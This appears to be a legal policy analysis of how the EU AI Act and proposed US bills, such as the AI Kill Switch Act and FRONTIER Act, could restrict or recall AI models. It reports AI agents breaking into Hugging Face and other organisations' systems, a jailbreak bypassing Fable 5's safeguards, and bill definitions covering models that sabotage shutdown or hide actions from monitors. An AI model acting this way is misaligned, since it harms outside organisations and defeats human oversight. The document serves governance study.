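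Recall law can cover products that fail because of deliberate misuse. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that could fail when owners overloaded their trucks, the D.C. Circuit held that a defect means a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by ordinary abuse that the manufacturer could foresee. Anthropic certainly foresaw jailbreaks. But a court applying the same test to a model would have to decide what counts as a significant number and how much weight to give a failure that harmed nobody.

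Cars and medical devices also have agencies with both technical knowledge and the power to act. In the United States, CAISI can test AI models but can't license or suspend them. The export control bureau had the power to stop Fable 5, at least in the Commerce Department's view, but it normally judges what Americans may send abroad and to whom. CAISI lacks legal authority more than expertise. It probably knows more about testing a frontier model than the DMV knows about testing a driverless car.

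### Slow rules and missed dangers

Writing such rules takes a long time. The DMV issued a draft of its new regulations in August 2024 and adopted the final version 20 months later, nearly three years after it had needed partial restrictions for Cruise. Federal recalls can be even slower when a manufacturer resists. NHTSA began investigating air-bag inflators made by ARC Automotive in 2015 and reached only an initial decision in September 2023, when it estimated that about 52 million were defective. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

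The Assembly's researchers found that the DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports, because its rules did not require companies to report them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the company left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. The 2026 rules require companies to report immobilised cars and to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Claims Journal reported in July that the Trump administration was still working on federal safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

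An emergency stop can still be fast if the power to order it already exists. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after the Burlingame incident, and the FDA can halt sales of a device on the day it finds the device dangerous.

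## The European Union's power to restrict or recall a general-purpose model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. These models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act is the main law that both imposes duties on AI developers in advance and lets a regulator stop a model after release. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for these models, and national regulators have no power of their own over them under the Act.

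### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* quotes the definition, which covers risks with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would therefore be a proper subject for the AI Office.

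In practice, the main test is how much computation went into training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by May 2026. Training compute is a crude measure of danger because it ignores safeguards, but a developer can calculate it before release, without waiting for an incident.

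### Duties before and after release

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may create;
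- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

Testing and risk assessment start before release and continue while the model is on the market. But unlike a robotaxi company in California, the developer doesn't need anyone's approval to launch.

Most large developers meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Signatories report a model's risks to the AI Office when they release it. Each signatory also sets its own written limit on acceptable risk in advance and promises to restrict or withdraw any model that exceeds it.

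The duty to report incidents is of limited use against jailbreaks. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone misuses it would not normally qualify.

Companies and officials can disagree even about actual intrusions. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI had not filed an incident report, and said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaw. Because OpenAI had reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting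 its reporting duty narrowly.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The amendments also left the enforcement powers in place. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes the amendments, marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93. Article 92 still refers to alerts under Article 90, and the procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July still rely on the fining power in Article 101.

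The package strengthened the AI Office's power over finished products. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the office exclusive responsibility for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in very large platforms, such as Grok within X. The office can have such a product withdrawn or recalled. So far, the duties it enforces on these products mostly concern labelling and a list of banned practices. To act on a jailbreak of a model like Fable 5, it would have to use its powers over models.

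### From an alert to a recall

The European Commission has appointed 60 outside experts, most of them academics, to a scientific panel under the AI Act. Under the Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about any model that it reasonably suspects of creating a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. Issuing one requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 votes, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then investigate but is not required to.

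Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, even without an alert from the panel. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do this if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it request access to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

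Access like this would have helped in June to test whether Amazon's technique reached Mythos's special abilities. The AI Office could also immediately appoint panel members as its testers, after considering their links to the developer over at least the previous year. An investor and business partner like Amazon would almost certainly fail that check.

Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

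1. comply with its basic duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and having a representative in the EU;
2. reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
3. restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also disables the model for people who already have it. The two have nearly the same effect on a hosted model, but recalling a model with published weights would have little practical effect because the provider cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded.

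Article 93 oddly requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern before the Commission can ask a company for a safeguard such as a better filter, but not before it can ask the company to withdraw or recall the model. A judge would probably fill the gap with the EU's general principle of proportionality, which bars an authority from using a harsher measure than it needs, so the Commission would be unwise to request a recall without an evaluation.

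A developer that refuses a Commission request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Commission's text of *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding, but that figure does not appear in the article. He estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as a company refused to comply, but it sets no rate for them. A company willing to pay could therefore keep its model online for some time.

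### The developer's rights

Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that EU law gives to makers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an emergency, the Commission can impose the measure first and hear the developer afterwards.

Developers get more protection before a fine. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

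A company could also ask the EU courts to annul the decision to restrict its model. The restriction would stay in force during the case unless the company persuaded a judge to suspend it. Still, Anthropic would have had much more legal recourse than it had under American export law in June.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The Commission provided for emergency orders in its procedural rules in July, since the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention them. Before opening a case for a fine, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach of the Act on first examination.

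The Commission cannot issue an interim order against a dangerous model if its developer has broken no rule. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company can comply with it and still release a model that someone can jailbreak.

A developer could also challenge the legal basis of the emergency power. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, but an order to withdraw a product from the market looks like more than a procedural detail. EU legislators put the Commission's interim powers over social networks in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the new rules only set out how it does so urgently. However, the rules provide for orders, while Article 93 provides for requests. Article 101 also doesn't list defying an interim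 order as a ground for a fine. No court appears to have considered the question.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission calls the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, the mildest of its enforcement powers, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia.

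OpenAI and Anthropic faced more pointed questions after incidents involving their models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The AI Office's formal requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

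Lawyers told Constantin that these incidents may fall outside the Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent on another company's live servers is operating in those conditions, even if its developer didn't intend it to. The exemption would not cover a model that customers can already use, even if a researcher found its flaw.

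The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, but neither it nor the Commission has announced a qualified alert. The Commission also has not announced a compulsory evaluation, an interim order, a recall or a fine. Uuk summarises a November open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the full range of powers.

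### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. The July amendments call for "adequate" resources without giving a number.

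Thirty-six people could probably investigate one serious jailbreak, particularly with the panel's help, but they would struggle to investigate several at once while also checking the risk reports for dozens of models.

Before August, the office also had trouble getting access to models. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. According to IAPP, a spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. The Commission can now compel access under threat of a fine, but has not announced doing so.

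### A jailbreak reported from outside

Suppose a university team in Belgium finds a technique that bypasses the safeguards of an American company's hosted model and gets it to write working attacks on software that European hospitals use. Nobody has misused the technique yet. The team tells the company, which replies that the problem is minor.

Only the panel can issue a qualified alert, but the team can send its evidence to the AI Office or to a panel member. The office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, and another channel for companies that build products on a general-purpose model. The public tool takes complaints about AI systems, not models as such, so the team should complain about the company's chatbot. None of these routes obliges the office to act.

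The table shows the steps that could follow. The last column gives rough estimates, since the Commission has never completed the process.

| Step | What the panel or Commission must show | Legal minimum time | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (optional) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, and 31 votes | None | 1–3 weeks |
| Information request | The information is necessary to judge compliance | None; the Commission sets the deadline | 2–4 weeks |
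| Evaluation | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None; the Commission sets the deadline for access | 3–8 weeks |
| Request to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall | For a fix, a serious and substantiated concern; for the rest, that the measure is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days for a reply, unless urgent | 2–4 weeks |
| Fine for refusing | An intentional or negligent failure to comply | 21 days for a reply | 6 months to 2 years |
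| Interim order (possible from the start) | An urgent risk of serious damage, and a prima facie breach | None | A few days to 2 weeks |

On these estimates, the ordinary route from alert to recall takes 8 to 19 weeks, while the whole American shutdown of Fable 5 lasted less than three. The office could shorten the route by skipping the alert, or by sending its questions and preparing the tests at the same time. It could also start testing on the first day through an ordinary customer account, since the jailbreak works on a publicly available model.

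An interim order would be much faster, but the Commission would have to identify a breach. The company's dismissive reply would help the Commission show one. If the company never tested for this kind of attack, or left a serious report unanswered for weeks, the Commission could plausibly say that it had failed to assess and reduce a systemic risk. A breach would be hard to identify if the company had tested thoroughly and begun work on a fix that evening. Anthropic was closer to this second position in June, given the testing before Fable 5's launch.

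Most likely, the AI Office would telephone the company, and the company would fix the flaw before the formal process reached Article 93. If the company offered commitments during the talks, the Commission could make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's new classifier took a little over two weeks, so a fix could well arrive before the first formal reply was due.

### Objections and replies

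Critics reasonably argue that the Act's ordinary procedure is too slow. An attacker who learns of a jailbreak needs only hours to use it, while even a quick evaluation takes weeks. The Commission has also been slow to penalize social networks. It opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. Defenders can reply that much of the delay comes from gathering evidence and hearing the company, which protect users from losing a useful model over a mistaken report. They can also point to the interim order, but that power is untested and might not survive a legal challenge the first time the Commission uses it.

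Another complaint, from Just Security, is that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance explains how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. "Serious and substantiated concern" has no numerical threshold, so a company can't know in advance which jailbreak would meet it. The best reply is that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, whereas the code of practice makes each developer state its own limits, which the AI Office can then hold it to. That is better than having no published limit, as in the June case, but it favours developers that set themselves easy targets.

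A related problem, according to the open letter, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the EU has little capacity to check those declarations. The obvious remedy is the AI Office's power to evaluate models, but only if the office has enough staff to use it.

The EU's dependence on foreign companies is harder to address. The Decoder wrote in the spring that European regulators relied on AI companies to volunteer access. The August powers have changed the law, but most of the companies, their servers and their engineers remain in the United States or China. The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But a company that disliked a demand could leave the European market, and European users would then lose the model without a Commission recall. A large developer is unlikely to do this because of the market's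 size, but one with few European customers might be tempted.

A recall would also apply only within the EU. Like Italy's data bans, it would not stop an attacker in another country, and European security staff would lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. A request to fix the model would usually protect Europeans better, because a developer that improves its safeguards for European customers has little reason to keep the old ones elsewhere. A recall makes more sense when the danger comes from people in Europe using the model, for example if it manipulates its users.

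## American attempts to write the power into law

Congress has not given any agency a power designed to stop an AI model already in use, unlike the EU, which has given one to the European Commission. American officials rely on voluntary schemes, backed by the legally doubtful export controls that Lutnick used in June. By early December 2026, at least six proposals for a dedicated statutory power were in circulation, but none had become law.

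### What governs now

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government measure their models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and use the models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Participation is voluntary and doesn't protect a company from a shutdown, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model a week after the order, so officials could not have had a full 30 days with it under the new scheme.

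OpenAI was equally free, formally, to refuse when officials asked it in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such pressure seems to have become routine. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for federal standards, so it has a reason to stress their absence. But in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also think that a Senate proposal to license models would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

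The voluntary accord that developers signed in late September creates no statutory duty, although a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim that it deceived its customers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress has passed no law requiring such auditors, so the deadline seems to be backed mainly by what else the government could do to a company that ignored it. About two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other groups complained to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

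### State laws and California's suit against OpenAI

Three states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists them as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to report publicly on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that recent state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

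Neither law lets a state official order a company to withdraw a model. A state can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its duties under the law, but releasing a model that someone later jailbreaks is not in itself a breach. Amazon's finding would probably not have been a reportable incident under either law, because nobody had been hurt and nobody had lost control of the model. No California official has the kind of power over chatbots that the Department of Motor Vehicles has over Waymo's cars.

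Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California published recommendations on 18 November that call for baseline safety standards set by the state and would allow emergency shutdowns. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is a slow way to control a model. California sued four months after the break-in, and unless a judge grants an interim order, any remedy will have to wait until OpenAI has had a chance to defend itself. The case also concerns agents that OpenAI was testing internally, so winning would not necessarily give California a way to stop a product on sale.

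### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a company to do any of these things.

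The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires the Secretary to determine that a "covered incident has occurred" before using this power, so danger alone is not enough. The power is therefore narrower than Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) suggests in describing it as a power over models that the government considers too dangerous. Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also describes it more broadly, referring to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

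A covered incident can be any of four events:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

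Only the second requires harm. The Secretary could issue an order if a model briefly hid its actions from a monitor, although the order would have to be "proportionate". Much less of the bill deals with people who misuse a model that follows their instructions. The relevant definition was written for models that act on their own, so a lawyer would have to stretch it to argue that a jailbroken model helping a criminal is pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

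The bill does not count anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident. This protects companies that look hard for faults, but it might also exclude the break-in that prompted the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation". Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's servers. The sponsors could easily settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

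The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination, but the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company gets no notice before an order, which has no expiry date. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't reply within five days. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration doesn't pause the order, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

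CISA could adjust which companies and systems the law covers. Roll Call reports that CISA could also decide which incidents count, but the text doesn't give it that power. As written, the law would cover a company that offers a model through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for download, which makes some sense because the developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

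### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, contains the most detailed shutdown procedure so far. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model provides help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

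The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the catastrophe itself could be years away. The Secretary could act on a belief that a model made a billion-dollar cyberattack materially more likely, even without any sign that somebody was planning one.

The procedure has four stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
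2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, give the developer all the information behind the order, and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is earlier. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and reasons.
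4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but needs a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point.

Every order must describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how to do so. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days, while the public sees only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

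An order can be limited to particular people, purposes or means of access, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. It also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer evade it, which would include a cloud company that kept serving the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

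Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a developer could sue over an attempt to do so by other means. This would rule out a repeat of the June letter if the government gave catastrophic risk as its reason. The clause's effect on an informal request like the one to OpenAI is less clear. The clause covers "any action" that limits a model's release, but the remedy is to make the action unenforceable, and a request is already unenforceable.

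The bill would also create an official channel for some outside findings. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could still act on evidence from anyone else.

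LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, including most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan has since produced a revised version that keeps stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who backed the original, has not formally signed on to the revision.

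### The other proposals

Dario Amodei has called for a government power to block models after a third party has assessed them. A draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress suggests what terms the company would accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine companies and their models periodically, and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

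Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates prefer, uses the same two numbers, so the objection applies equally to it. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) makes the better criticism that the draft would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. That is probably true in practice, since officials can now block a model with little more than a phone call and an export letter, but part of the power they would lose may never have been lawful.

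Senate Republican leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The negotiators had published no text as of mid-September, so this account of the bill's terms relies on what aides and others close to the talks told Reuters.

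Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The government would set safety standards, and its own evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want an emergency power for models already in use, which Jacobs described as a "targeted" power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That trigger sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, though much depends on how the final bill defines those words. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three leading bills with support from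 both parties.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest in one respect, by requiring companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and his bill relies on outside assessors. Another bill would set up an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before release. To launch Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic would have had to give the board access by 25 April, less than three weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

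| Proposal | Who decides | When the government could act | Stronger state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | After a covered incident outside testing | Leaves them alone | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee; a revised version keeps state laws |
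| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Overrides some | Private draft, public since October |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still under discussion in September | Before the release of a model judged unsafe | Overrides them | No published text as of mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Before a dangerous release, or in serious and immediate danger | Keeps them | Discussion draft |
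| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval | Keeps them | Introduced in the Senate |

### Favouritism, capture, delay and speech

Both detailed House bills give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, who could use it to punish a developer, as officials may have punished Anthropic in June for its attitude. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints that person and can overrule them. The bill's main protection is that officials must write down their reasons, show the developer their evidence and inform Congress. An official could still act on a grudge, though these duties would make it harder to hide.

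Courts would normally supply the stronger check, but under the FRONTIER Act no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims, but only those that challenge the section itself or the Secretary's authority under the Act. A developer that accepted the law but accused the Secretary of using it to retaliate, as Anthropic successfully accused the Pentagon in San Francisco, would apparently have to wait. If the Secretary withdrew the order within 45 days, there might never be a final order to challenge. ARI (2026) also supports an emergency power, but with "prompt judicial review". The sponsors could allow that without weakening the power much, for instance by letting a judge hear the case while the order stayed in force.

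Regulatory capture means an industry comes to control the officials or rules meant to control it. ARI and its allies told the Senate that government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. Private assessors are an obvious weak point, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would leave that reason in place, since companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors would report on the market each year. But it would also protect assessors from most lawsuits after a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. The SAFE AI Act avoids the payment problem by using government testers, though officials who spend years inside a company may come to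 share its views.

Both developers and safety advocates complain about delay. Developers fear that their models will be held up while competitors release theirs, which is most likely under a licensing system like Schiff's. Rep. Obernolte's office responds that the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road". Maloy responds that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use. Safety advocates worry that the law will arrive too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, whereas Fable 5 was launched, shut down and relaunched in 22 days. The Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately.

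A uniform national rule might reduce delay for companies, and Obernolte uses this argument to support overriding state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. But until Congress passes a law, the state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for these models. Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious, and all three now leave stronger state laws in place, a change they call remarkable.

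The speech objection is the least developed. A model's replies are mostly text, and the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as publish it. An order that withdraws a chatbot from millions of people because of what it might tell a few of them somewhat resembles a ban on a reference library. Courts have not settled how far that protection covers text that no person wrote. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection by excluding information that people can already get in similar form elsewhere and letting the Secretary restrict a single use of a model. An order limited to help with cyberattacks would be much easier to defend than an order like June's.

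The Bureau of AI raises the more practical objection that the proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. None of them includes a method for estimating how likely a jailbreak is to cause 50 deaths. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by publishing none.

### June 2026 under the two House bills

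If the AI Kill Switch Act had been law on 12 June, it would not have allowed the shutdown, because Amazon's research was structured testing under any ordinary meaning of the words, and nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. The bill would have required Anthropic to be able to cut off a pattern of use, such as requests to repair insecure code, so the company might have had a narrower response ready when officials called. But the bill doesn't prevent the government from using other laws, so Lutnick could still have sent the same export letter.

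The FRONTIER Act would have changed more. Fable 5 presumably used enough computing power to count as a frontier model, so the first question would have been whether it posed a catastrophic risk. Officials believed that the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities, and if so, a billion-dollar attack was at least conceivable. A preliminary determination doesn't require a technical assessment, so Lutnick could probably have issued a provisional order that Friday.

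Anthropic would have replied, as it did in June, that other models could do the same things. The bill is inconsistent on this defence. It covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and help that anyone can get from GPT-5.5 is publicly available in the ordinary sense. But its exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", which rules out GPT-5.5. Anthropic's tests on eight other models might therefore have decided the case or counted for very little. Some of the flaws were already in public catalogues, which would have helped Anthropic under either clause.

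Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why he couldn't. Skipping this step would have been difficult to justify, because officials spent much of that afternoon arguing with the company by telephone. His order would also have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, neither of which Anthropic had in writing in June.

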